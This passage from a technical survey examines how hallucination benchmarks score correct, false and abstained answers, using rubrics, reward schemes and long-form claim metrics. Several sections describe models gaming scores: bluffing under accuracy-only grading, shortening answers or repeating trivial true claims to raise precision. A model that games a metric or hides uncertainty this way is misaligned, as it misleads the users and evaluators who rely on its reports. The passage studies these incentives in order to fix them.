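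Either change would have lowered the silent system's rank. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a conditional hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave false answers to about 49% of all questions. It scores about −10 with a penalty of 1 for each false answer and about +14 with a penalty of a half.

A benchmark could also set a minimum attempt rate and exclude any system below it. This removes the silent system without changing the penalty, but it pushes cautious systems that can answer some questions to guess at others. With a minimum of 50%, system C from the running example, which attempts 28 questions in 100, would have to answer 22 more. If one in five of those guesses were right, its net score would fall from 22 to about 9. A sensible minimum also depends on the test, because a system that can answer half of an easy set may be able to answer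 only a tenth of a hard one. Publishing the attempt rate next to the score shows readers which systems rarely answer, without pushing any system to guess.

Fourth place may be correct. On questions this hard, a user who loses as much from a false answer as they gain from a correct one would have done better with no system than with one that is wrong more often than right. The ranking looks absurd if it is read as a ranking of knowledge, but the accuracy column is better for that purpose.

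### Hedges, partial answers and empty replies

The number of abstentions depends on which replies count as abstentions, and benchmarks differ even on whether an empty reply does. The grading instructions for AA-Omniscience treat an empty reply as "not attempted". In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) accept only the exact reply "IDK" from the models they train, and count an empty or cut-off reply as an error.

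Replies that give an answer and also express doubt are more common. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) asks the model to follow its answer with "sure" or "unsure" and treats every "unsure" reply as an abstention, even though it contains an answer. Under SimpleQA's rules, a hedged wrong answer still counts as false.

Partial answers raise a similar problem. AA-Omniscience's grader instructions include three examples with numbers. If the reference answer is 28 million dollars, "28.1 million" is only partly correct because it gives more detail than the reference. If the reference is "100 million", "100.2 million" is fully correct. If the question asks for a software version and the reference is 1.5.0, "1.5" is incorrect, although the instructions describe it as correct but incomplete. The second and third examples follow from a rule that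 ordinary numbers must match to the last significant figure and version numbers must match exactly, but the first seems to conflict with that rule.

These choices matter more as the penalty rises. Suppose two replies in 100 are wrong answers with a hedge. Counting them as abstentions instead of false answers adds 2 × L points to the score, which is 2 points at L = 1 and 18 at L = 9. Marking a correct answer as false costs even more, 1 + L points. Terven and colleagues, who graded by matching text automatically, had 150 replies reviewed by a person with help from ChatGPT. The review found that 40 of the replies marked as errors were in fact correct. (They had chosen the sample to cover different kinds of case, so it does not give an error rate for the whole test.)

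Kalai and colleagues call the division into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy". A person who is unsure of someone's birthday might say "sometime in autumn", which is more useful than an abstention and safer than "September 30". A model can also leave out a doubtful detail or ask the user a question. Kalai and colleagues defend the three categories as an improvement on two, because a test that marks answers only as right or wrong has no category for any of these responses.

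### Was the abstention justified?

A linear rule gives every abstention the same value. "I don't know" earns as much on a question the system would have got right as on one it would have got wrong. An and Xu separate the two cases by comparing a model before and after training. They call a question known if the original model answered it correctly and unknown if it answered falsely. The replies of the trained model then fall into five groups:

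| | Correct | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known questions | N1 | N2 | N3 |
| Unknown questions | – | N4 | N5 |

N3 counts needless abstentions and N5 counts justified ones. An and Xu calculate one F-score for answering and another for abstaining:

F(answering) = 2 × N1 / (2 × N1 + 2 × N2 + N3 + N4)

F(abstaining) = 2 × N5 / (2 × N5 + N3 + N4)

The first score divides the number of correct answers by the average of the number of known questions and the number of attempts. The second score divides the number of justified abstentions by the average of the number of unknown questions and the number of abstentions. The overall reliability score is the harmonic mean of the two.

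Suppose system B is a retrained version of system A, which answered all 100 questions and got 50 right. Of the 50 questions A got right (the known questions), B answers 42 correctly and 2 falsely, and abstains on 6. Of the 50 unknown questions, it answers 16 falsely and abstains on 34. Its F-scores are 84/110 = 0.76 for answering and 68/90 = 0.76 for abstaining. If all 40 abstentions had fallen on unknown questions, B's totals would still be 42 correct, 18 false and 40 abstained, but its F-score for abstaining would rise to 80/90 = 0.89. Any rule that uses only c, i and a would give both cases the same score.

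A silent system gets zero for answering, and a system that never abstains gets zero for abstaining, so both have a reliability score of zero. Used alone, the F-score for abstaining can reward silence. On Natural Questions, Qwen2.5-7B started with an accuracy of 27.6%, so about 72.4% of the questions were unknown. A model that always abstained would score 2 × 72.4/(72.4 + 100), or 84%. R-Tuning produced a model that scored 84.5% even though it answered only 4.5% of the questions correctly. An and Xu's own method scored 80.1%, which is worse than silence, but its accuracy was 20.4%. The reliability score ranks the three more sensibly, with 66.8% for An and Xu's method, 38.7% for R-Tuning and zero for silence.

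The measure works for comparing training methods that start from the same model. It cannot rank models from different developers, because each model would have its own set of known questions. The table also has no cell for questions that a model learns to answer during training. On one dataset, An and Xu's method raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 48.8% to 59.4%, so at least 10.6% of the questions had no cell.

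Another problem is that An and Xu judge abstentions in hindsight. They count an abstention as needless whenever the original model happened to be right, regardless of the penalty L for a false answer. But if a system has a 60% chance of being right, abstaining is better than answering at L = 3 and worse at L = 1.

### Instructions to guess and instructions to abstain

The same model can abstain on most questions or almost none, depending on the prompt. When prompted with only the questions from SimpleQA Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82%, so Haiku's accuracy could not exceed 18%, even if it could have answered more of them correctly.

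Epoch AI wanted to measure knowledge, so it began telling models to guess. It compared nine candidate instructions with no instruction, using all 1,000 questions and 12 models, and chose one that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test". It also retired the scores it had measured without the instruction.

The AA-Omniscience prompt encourages models to abstain when they don't have an answer, because the test partly measures how well they identify questions they can't answer. Different prompts suit different tests, but a truthfulness score should not combine accuracy measured under one prompt with a false-claim rate measured under another.

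Language models don't always abstain when told to answer only if they know. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

A rubric is open if the prompt states how answers will be scored, and closed if it doesn't. Epoch AI's prompt rules out any penalty, so it is in effect an open rubric with L = 0. AA-Omniscience's prompt is only partly open, because it leaves out the size of the penalty.

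### Why accuracy rewards guessing

The case for open rubrics starts from a short proof by Kalai and colleagues about what they call binary grading, which scores a correct answer 1 and everything else, including an abstention, 0. A model that is unsure which answer is correct still gives each plausible answer some probability, which is that answer's expected score. At least one of these probabilities is above zero, and an abstention always scores 0, so abstaining is never the best response. For example, a blind guess at someone's birthday has a higher expected score than an abstention.

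The proof doesn't depend on how the model works or how much it knows, so it also applies to a model that can search the web when its search fails to settle the question. In an OpenAI post about the paper, Kalai and colleagues add that accuracy will never reach 100% because some real questions are unanswerable. They also say false answers are not inevitable, since a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

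To see how common binary grading is, they examined ten widely used benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Scoring | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| BBH | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | Match with the reference answer | None |
| HLE | Multiple choice or match with the reference answer | None |
| IFEval | Automatic check that the model followed instructions | None |
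| SWE-bench | Whether a software repair passes its tests | None |
| WildBench | Marks from 1 to 10 by a language model | Partial |

Nine of the ten tests use binary grading. WildBench is the exception, but judging by its marking guide, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a falsehood. Language models grade several of the tests and will sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as correct, which adds slightly to the incentive to bluff.

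Kalai and colleagues conclude that another specialised hallucination test would change little, because a developer whose model abstains more would score higher on that test but lower on the nine others. They would rather change the scoring of established benchmarks. On SWE-bench, for example, a model could then decline to submit a software fix it doubts.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a sentence to each question that states the confidence threshold, the penalty for a mistake and the score for "I don't know", much like the instructions in exams with negative marking. The penalty should ideally reflect the harm a false answer does, but they consider that impractical because the harm varies with the question, the application and the user. Even a fairly arbitrary threshold can give an objective test if the question states it.

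Under a closed rubric, a model has to use one level of caution for every penalty, and a level that suits L = 1 is too low for L = 9. An open rubric states the penalty in the prompt, so the same model can abstain more often at L = 9 than at L = 1 and could be the best at every threshold. Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioural calibration. A tester can check for it by comparing a model's correct and false answers across thresholds, without asking the model for a numerical probability.

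### Do models follow a stated penalty?

Kalai and colleagues tested the idea in their 2026 *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They ran four models on SimpleQA at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, with open and closed rubrics. Even with an open rubric, every model scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. This means that fewer than 75% of each model's answers were right at a penalty of 3, where the threshold was 75%, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9, where it was 90%. A model that accurately estimated its chances of being right and followed the rubric would have had an expected score of at least zero at every penalty, because it could always have abstained.

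The experiment also included a consistency check, which turns unstable answers into abstentions. The check raises the score if the answers it removes are correct less often than the break-even probability, which depends on the penalty. If 40% of the unstable answers are correct, removing ten of them lowers the score by 4 points at L = 0 but raises it by 2 points at L = 1 and by 50 points at L = 9. The check can't catch an error that a model repeats every time.

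Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold. Even a model that follows open rubrics perfectly would need a default level of caution for ordinary questions, which its developer would have to choose.

A model that breaks a stated rule may have misjudged its chances of being correct or failed to apply the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of open models, includes a condition that separates the two. The researchers first tell the model never to abstain and record its answer. They then show it that answer with a stated probability of being correct, add the threshold rule, and ask whether it will give the answer or abstain. The model only has to compare two numbers, such as a 60% probability and a 75% threshold. The researchers also swap the order of the two options, so that a habit of picking the first one isn't mistaken for a decision.

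*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tests 11 leading models on questions from GSM8K and two multiple-choice sets. The prompt states a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer and tells the model to maximise its expected reward. At L = 100, the break-even probability is 100/101, or about 99%, so a model should answer only when it is nearly certain.

A stated scoring rule can also favor guessing when the tester hopes the model will abstain. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removes the correct option from multiple-choice questions, so abstaining is the only good response. The prompt offers 4 points for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −0.5, −1 or −2 for a wrong answer. As fractions of the reward for a correct answer, the penalties are 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, with break-even probabilities of 11%, 20% and 33%. If a model sees four options and assumes that one is right, it would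 expect a blind guess to have a 25% chance, which is above the break-even probability for the two smaller penalties. Guessing would then follow the rule, and the model's mistake would be assuming that one of the options was correct.

### Training on the score

A developer can also build the penalty into training. Wei and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning. For each question, the model writes a group of responses, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

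With binary rewards, a correct answer earns +1 and anything else earns −1. If a group contains one false answer and one abstention, both get −1 and training favors neither. TruthRL gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a false answer. In the same group, the abstention now scores above the average of −0.5 and becomes more likely. In a group with one correct answer and one abstention, the abstention scores below the average of +0.5 and becomes less likely. In general, training makes abstention more likely when a group has more false answers than correct ones, which is the net score's 50% break-even point applied to one question at a time.

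The best-known results come from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on CRAG, with retrieved documents to draw on:

| Training | Correct | False | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| Imitation of correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0.0% | 1.4 |
| Binary rewards | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
| TruthRL (+1, 0, −1) | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |

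Binary rewards gave the highest accuracy and almost eliminated abstention. TruthRL's accuracy was 3.7 points lower than that of binary rewards, but its false-answer rate was 20.1 points lower, so it scores higher at any penalty per false answer above 3.7/20.1, or about 0.18. TruthRL also gave more correct answers than the untrained model and fewer than half as many false ones. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained on 84.5% and answered the rest falsely, while some other methods answered nearly the whole subset falsely.

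The gain carried over only partly to MuSiQue, a harder set of multi-step questions. With retrieval, training reduced the Llama model's false answers there from 73.0% to 15.9% and raised its net score from −60.5 to −0.9, still slightly below the zero it would score by always abstaining. Wei and colleagues tried two models, with and without retrieval, and TruthRL's score on MuSiQue was below zero in all four cases.

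They also varied the reward for an abstention during training, from −0.5 to 0 to 0.5. In the terms of the linear rule, these rewards correspond to penalties of 1/3, 1 and 3, or break-even probabilities of 25%, 50% and 75%. Wei and colleagues compared the three resulting models by net score and found that a reward of 0 was best. But the net score itself gives an abstention 0 points, so it favours the model trained on the same rule. Their figures allow the comparison at other weights, by adding the weight times the share of abstentions to the net score:

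| Reward for abstaining in training | Correct / false / abstained | Score if an abstention is worth −0.5 | Worth 0 | Worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7 / 26.9 / 15.4 | 23.1 | 30.8 | 38.5 |
| 0 | 56.6 / 19.4 / 24.0 | 25.2 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 / 15.8 / 33.7 | 17.9 | 34.7 | 51.6 |
| Silent system | 0 / 0 / 100 | −50.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 |

If an abstention is worth half a point, the model trained with that reward scores highest, though only by about two points. But the model trained with a reward of −0.5 scores lower than the one trained with 0 even when an abstention is worth −0.5, so punishing abstention seems to have been a poor choice at every weight in the table.

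Wei and colleagues varied the weight given to abstentions in a separate comparison of TruthRL with four other methods, and TruthRL came first at every weight they tried. At a weight of 0.5, TruthRL scored 49.2 and R-Tuning came second with 24.5, but both scored below the 50 that a model would get by refusing every question.

Wei and colleagues tested a variant that rewarded only justified abstentions, and its net score on CRAG was 32.7, lower than the simpler scheme's 37.2. They sampled 256 responses to each training question and marked the question as beyond the model's knowledge if none was correct. An abstention on such a question then earned +1. They attribute the lower score to the fixed labels, which go out of date as the model learns.

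### Training to a requested threshold

TruthRL trains a model for one penalty, but under an open rubric a model should change its behaviour when the threshold changes. Terven and colleagues tried to train Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, to do this. The prompt states a threshold t, and the reward is 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a false one and 0 for an abstention. The Decision Score is based on the same rescaled penalty rule.

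They trained the model on factual questions from the TriviaQA dataset at thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, then tested it at 65% and 85%, which were not used in training. For comparison, they trained another version with the same prompts but a reward that always used 75%. They also tried two filters on the unchanged model, each of which shows an answer only if its estimated chance of being right is above the threshold. The basic filter takes this estimate from the original model's own rating of the answer, adjusted to match how often the model is right. The learned selector takes it from a copy of the model trained to recognise correct answers.

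The scores below are points per 100 questions, averaged over the two thresholds and, for the trained versions, over three training runs:

| Method | Answered (TriviaQA) | Correct, of answered (TriviaQA) | Score (TriviaQA) | Score (NQ-Open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in prompt | 79.4% | 57.1% | −14.12 | −27.86 |
| Trained, reward fixed at 75% | 46.3% | 69.0% | −2.67 | −7.69 |
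| Trained, reward follows threshold | 27.6% | 77.9% | +0.91 | −2.25 |
| Basic filter | 20.2% | 77.0% | +2.42 | −3.08 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 85.5% | +4.25 | −1.20 |
| Silent system | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

The original model answered too often, like the four models in the *Nature* experiment. Only 57% of its answers were right, although the prompts set a minimum of 65% or 85%.

Reinforcement learning made the model more cautious, but its caution barely changed with the requested threshold. When the threshold rose from 65% to 85%, the share of questions it answered fell by only 2.0 points. With a fixed reward, the share fell by 2.2 points, so the prompt had about the same effect whether or not the reward changed with the threshold. The score was 3.6 points higher on average with the changing reward, but it was lower in one of the three training runs, and the 99% interval for the difference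 runs from −2.2 to +8.4.

Part of the difficulty may come from comparing responses within a group. If all the responses to a question are answers, a higher threshold lowers every reward by the same amount, and a correct answer still earns exactly one point more than a false one. The threshold therefore affects the comparison only in groups that mix answers and abstentions. Terven and colleagues point this out but don't claim that it explains their results.

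Any penalty seems to be much better than none. An earlier experiment with the same model compared the threshold reward with one that gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. At thresholds of 60% and 80%, the model trained with the penalty scored 16.7 points higher on TriviaQA and 30.9 points higher on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions.

On TriviaQA, raising the learned selector's threshold from 65% to 85% increased the share of shown answers that were right from 83.8% to 88.7%. The basic filter showed only two answers out of 2,000 at the 85% threshold. A selector also lets a developer change the threshold without retraining the model that writes the answers, though every answer needs a second scoring step.

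On NQ-Open, however, no method scored above zero. Terven and colleagues had adjusted the selector's probability estimates on TriviaQA and used them unchanged on the new questions, where they were too high. Only 54% of the answers the selector showed were right at the 65% threshold, and 66% at the 85% threshold. Part of the shortfall arose because the automatic grading had rejected some correct answers. After the human review corrected a sample of the grades, the selector's score rose from −1.20 to −0.40, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to +0.6, so it is unclear whether the selector was any better than a system that never answers.

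## Scoring long answers that contain many claims

Each question on a short-answer test has a single outcome, but a biography or a product comparison can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. Testers therefore split a long response into separate claims, check each one against evidence, and combine the verdicts into a score. The number of claims depends on what the model writes, whereas a short-answer test has a fixed number of questions, even if the model leaves some unanswered.

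### Splitting a response and checking its claims

Later methods followed the approach of FActScore, a 2023 method for scoring biographies. A language model splits the text into short statements that each contain one piece of information, then checks them against a Wikipedia page. In 2024, Google researchers released LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that call for long answers on 38 topics, with a checker called SAFE that uses Google searches instead of Wikipedia.

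The score depends on how the text is split into claims. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, show SAFE splitting a remark about Longwood House into the claims that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. If the house were not a museum, one mistake would produce three unsupported claims and one supported one. Their method, VeriScore, extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, and leaves out advice and opinions. Three raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's 93% of the time. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that FActScore results change with the splitting method, and that a higher score does not necessarily mean a better split.

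A claim that VeriScore labels "unsupported" may also be true, because the label covers claims on which search results are inconclusive as well as those they contradict. When Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims from search results, 55% were supported, under 3% were contradicted, and the rest were inconclusive. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compared VeriScore's verdicts with those of two annotators on claims where the annotators agreed. VeriScore was correct for 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so it probably makes models look less accurate than they are.

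### Why the share of supported claims rewards short answers

The simplest score is factual precision, the share of claims that are supported. It applies attempted accuracy to claims, so a model can raise it by saying less.

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at several lengths. Precision was 94.5% at about 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. They concluded that precision fell mainly because the model ran out of facts it had learned well. Early errors seemed to cause few later ones: when the researchers put a false detail in the first sentence and let the model continue, precision in the rest of the text hardly changed (91.2%, against 90.8% without the false detail). A model that gives shorter answers can therefore score higher without having learned more facts.

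Repeating a true claim can also raise the score. *Core* (2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times can get a perfect score.

Training on precision brings out these weaknesses. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that it produced shorter and less detailed answers. Rewarding detail as well can make a model drift off the subject. Asked who Leon Wildes is, one model replied that he is an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Their final reward has three parts:

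reward = supported / (all claims + 1) + v1 × log(1 + supported) + v2 × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer)

Because of the logarithm, each additional supported claim adds less to the score than the one before. If only the first term counted, adding a claim to an answer with 20 supported claims out of 25 would raise the expected score only if that claim had more than a 77% chance of being supported. Including the logarithmic term with v1 = 0.1 lowers this threshold to about 68%. After training, the model's precision across six benchmarks was 23.1 points higher on average, and its answers contained 23% more supported claims.

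Precision is undefined (0/0) for a response with no claims, and how such responses are scored can decide the result. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* counts them as zero, which gives a method called FAITH a precision of 0.101 on one dataset. Leaving them out raises it to 0.781. If the score is an average over responses, these two figures imply that about 13% of FAITH's responses contained any claims (0.101/0.781). The paper recommends publishing claim counts and abstention rates alongside the score.

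### F1@K

LongFact's measure, F1@K, adds a target number of supported claims, K. As Song and colleagues define it,

precision = supported / (supported + unsupported)

recall = supported / K, or 1 if there are more than K supported claims

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer with no supported claims scores 0. If an answer has at most K supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2 × supported / (all claims + K). This is the F-score for short answers, with K in place of the number of questions.

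The table compares three invented answers to the same prompt:

| Answer | Supported / unsupported | Precision | Net count | F1@K, K = 64 | F1@K, K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 3 / 0 | 1.00 | 3 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Medium | 20 / 5 | 0.80 | 15 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Long | 30 / 15 | 0.67 | 15 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

The brief answer has the highest precision. The medium and long answers tie at 15 on net count, which is supported claims minus unsupported ones. On F1@K, the long answer scores higher than the medium one when K is 64 and lower when K is 20, and they tie when K is 25.

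The long answer adds 20 claims to the medium one, and half of the added claims are supported. When K is 64, the medium answer is well short of the target, so another claim raises its score if the chance that the claim is supported is above 22%, half the current score. When K is 20, the medium answer already has full recall, so another claim can only affect precision and helps only if its chance of being supported is above 80%. Although K looks like a setting for length, it therefore determines how many false claims an answer can add along with extra detail before its score falls.

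The tie in the net count is also sensitive to checking errors. If VeriScore's error rates applied here, about a third of the claims marked unsupported would actually be supported. Correcting for both kinds of error would give net counts of about 17 for the medium answer and 24 for the long one.

A linear rule for long answers needs a limit, because a model could otherwise keep earning points by adding easy claims. One option is to cap the credit at K and subtract a fixed penalty for each unsupported claim. With K = 20 and a penalty of 1, the medium answer scores 20 − 5 = 15 and the long one 20 − 15 = 5. K would then set only the desired length, since the penalty would determine how much each error lowers the score.

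*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes K as the number of supported facts a user wants, but users rarely specify one. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the responses of all the models they tested, which was 32 for LongFact, 26 for biographies and 11 for a set of ordinary chatbot requests. A model's score can therefore change when the tester adds models whose responses contain more claims. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, object to this dependence on the models under evaluation.

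Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favours longer outputs. An earlier version of GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote about sixteen sentences per response and averaged 56.0, while a newer version wrote about nine and averaged 43.5. They attribute the difference in scores to length.

Jafari and colleagues replace K with a list of facts extracted from documents about the topic, and define recall as the share of the list that a response covers. On 200 LongFact prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about eight claims for every fact on the list, and GPT-4o mini made about five. Despite the extra claims, Gemini's recall was only slightly higher, at 44.4% against 42.6%, and its precision was ten points lower. The list can still miss relevant facts that the documents leave out. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) avoids that problem by using data on 157 races for which all the relevant facts are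 known. Grok 4.3 had the highest precision of the leading models, at 0.89, but covered only 0.46 of the facts and came last on the F-score.

### GAMUT: a fixed checklist with a penalty for contradictions

In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) set a checklist for each question before any model answers it. Their benchmark, GAMUT, has 1,813 questions that someone wearing smart glasses might ask about an object in view, such as what a dish is and how to prepare it. The checklists average 15 items. A language model drafts them from web sources, and people revise them. When an item has many acceptable answers, it requires a minimum number, such as at least two of seven listed dishes.

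A language model gives one of four verdicts on each item: the response meets it, partially meets it, misses it or contradicts it. With M, P, S and C as the numbers of each verdict, in that order, the score is

(M + λP + μC) / (M + P + S + |μ|C)

Here λ is 0.5, so a partially met item earns half a point, and μ is −2, so a contradiction loses two points. A contradiction also counts as two items in the denominator. This keeps the score between −1 and 1, because a response that contradicts every item gets −2C/2C = −1. If each contradiction counted as only one item, that response would get −2.

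Suppose a checklist has ten items, and a response meets six, partially meets one and misses two. The score depends on what it does with the tenth:

| Tenth item | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Met | 7.5 / 10 | 0.75 |
| Missing | 6.5 / 10 | 0.65 |
| Contradicted | (6.5 − 2) / 11 | 0.41 |

A correct statement gains 0.10 over silence and a contradiction loses 0.24, so the break-even probability is 0.24/0.34, or about 71%. Because the rule is not linear, the break-even depends on the response's current score. On a long checklist, the effective penalty is about 2 plus that score, so the break-even is 67% for a response that scores 0 and close to 75% for a nearly perfect one. That range is much narrower than the F-score's, and even weak systems must be fairly confident in a statement before including it raises their expected score.

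GAMUT calculates this score separately for three groups of items and then averages them, with a weight of 0.6 for critical content, 0.3 for valuable content and 0.1 for context. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7%. Omissions were far more common than contradictions for every model:

| Model | Met | Partially met | Missing | Contradicted | GAMUT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.2% | 11.5% | 29.2% | 4.1% | 58.7% |
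| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.3% | 13.5% | 38.6% | 2.6% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 11.5% | 30.5% | 5.9% | 51.8% |

Claude Opus 4.8 ranks above Gemini 2.5 Pro even though it met fewer items, partly because it contradicted fewer than half as many. With equally weighted items and a linear rule, Claude would lead only if the penalty were above about 1.8. Claude's lead also depends on the images. When Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues rewrote the questions to name the object, Gemini scored 66.2% and Claude 59.9%.

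The choice of judge mattered less. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, used as judges, ranked all 14 models in the same order.

A fixed checklist stops a model from gaining points just by making more claims, but it can miss falsehoods. Naming a dish that is not among the seven does not change the score, so an invented dish would lower the score only if it contradicted another item.

### The gate in FACTS Grounding

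FACTS Grounding, which Google released before the FACTS Leaderboard, scores each response as a whole. Each of its 1,719 prompts contains a document and a request, and the model must answer from the document alone. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as inaccurate if it makes any factual claim that the document doesn't support. Three language models judge each response, and the score is the share of responses judged accurate, averaged across the three judges.

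This rule favours short answers even more strongly than precision does. If each claim has a 98% chance of being supported, independently of the others, a response passes 90% of the time with five claims, 60% with 25 and 40% with 45. In the example above, only the brief answer would pass.

Jacovi and colleagues therefore count a response as inaccurate if it does not address the request, even if its claims are accurate. In one of their examples, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The reply "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is consistent with the document but gives no reasons, so it fails. The rule is lenient, because a response fails only if all three judges reject it. It removes the worst evasions but gives no extra credit for a fuller answer.

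The gate had a small effect in the results from early 2025. Jacovi and colleagues put the reduction in scores at 1% to 5%, though the averages in their tables fall by 0.4 to 2.9 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash dropped from 85.8 to 82.9, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental took first place from it despite dropping from 85.6 to 83.6. The gaps between the two models, with and without the gate, are well within the margin of error, so the change of leader means little. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training a language model, still uses the benchmark and the lenient gate, with newer judges.

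*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a similar all-or-nothing rule as a training reward. The reward has no such gate, but a separate training term keeps the model close to its original behaviour, which should limit the drift towards empty answers.

### Claims of unequal importance

Precision and F1@K give every claim the same weight. If a user asks only how many planets the solar system has, an answer that says nine and then describes the real eight correctly gets a high score, even though it answers the question wrong.

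Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, measured this problem by taking paragraph-length responses to 6,733 questions and either falsifying or deleting the most important piece of information. They then compared ordinary precision with a version that counts only the claims that a language model labels vital. These are the results for questions with a single answer:

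| Measure | Original | Key fact false | Key fact missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, all claims | 82.6% | 76.6% | 82.8% |
| Precision, vital claims | 72.8% | 48.7% | 72.2% |
| Recall, vital facts | 52.4% | 36.7% | 27.5% |

Counting only vital claims makes a false key fact much more visible, but neither form of precision detects a missing key fact; that requires measuring recall. The method also works less well for open-ended requests such as biographies, where it is unclear whether occupation matters more than birthplace, and where falsifying the key fact lowered vital precision by only seven points.

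Wanner and colleagues don't say where the weights should come from. Jafari and colleagues have a language model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for how central it is to the topic. *MAD-Fact* (2025) weights each fact by how many models in a group of strong models mention it, which would undervalue an important fact that most models don't know. GAMUT's three groups are based on human review, but the weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are still a choice. When each group has the average number of items, a critical item counts about twice as much as a valuable one and about three and a half times as much as a context item.

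All-or-nothing scoring ignores importance altogether, since an unsupported aside makes a response inaccurate just as a wrong conclusion does.

### Errors with a common cause

The five unsupported claims in the medium answer might be five separate mistakes, or one wrong share price and four ratios calculated from it. Precision is 0.80 in both cases. If the linked errors counted once, precision would be 20/21, or 0.95, and the net count would be 19 instead of 15. GAMUT's judge also assesses each item independently, so a model that mistakes one dish for another could contradict several items with that one mistake. In FACTS Grounding, the penalty is the same for one error, five linked errors or five separate errors.

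Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) group errors by cause in *AgenticFinBench*, which uses 230 financial questions to test 18 combinations of a language model and the software that runs it. Each response first gets up to 100 points from a list of criteria. An automated auditor then checks its factual claims, and errors that share a cause lose points only once. The penalty is 3 points for a minor error, 12 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, and a critical error also caps the total at 60. If the errors in the share price and its four ratios counted as major, the response would lose 12 points for them, compared with 40 under a flat penalty of 8 points per claim.

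A small share of false claims can affect a large share of responses. Zhou and colleagues define a hallucinated claim as one that has no basis in the system's own research and that other evidence refutes. Across the 18 systems, such claims made up between 0.03% and 2.38% of all claims, but between 0.9% and 47.0% of responses contained at least one. A penalty per claim would barely lower the score of the worst of these systems, while an all-or-nothing rule would fail almost half of its responses.

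Financial experts compared pairs of answers without seeing the scores. On pairs whose order the audit had reversed, they agreed with the final score 66.1% of the time, with a flat penalty of 8 points per hallucinated claim 54.7% of the time, and with the score before the audit 19.9% of the time. On randomly chosen pairs, the final score did only slightly better than the flat penalty (73.3% against 71.3%). The final score combines graded penalties, caps and grouping by cause, so the comparison doesn't show how much the grouping contributes.

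## How the choice of rule changes which system ranks first

On a short-answer test, the shares of correct, false and missing answers are enough to apply every rule. The table scores the four invented systems in points out of 100:

| Rule | A (50/50/0) | B (42/18/40) | C (25/3/72) | D (0/0/100) | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (L = 0) | 50 | 42 | 25 | 0 | A |
| Product | 50.0 | 49.2 | 27.2 | 0 | A |
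| F-score | 50.0 | 52.5 | 39.1 | 0 | B |
| c@1 | 50.0 | 58.8 | 43.0 | 0 | B |
| Net score (L = 1) | 0 | 24 | 22 | 0 | B |
| Rate mixture, 2:1 | 33.3 | 51.0 | 48.7 | 33.3 | B |
| Rate mixture, 1:1 | 25.0 | 55.5 | 60.5 | 50.0 | C |
| Attempted accuracy | 50 | 70 | 89 | undefined | C |
| Linear, L = 3 | −100 | −12 | 16 | 0 | C |
| Linear, L = 9 | −400 | −120 | −2 | 0 | D |

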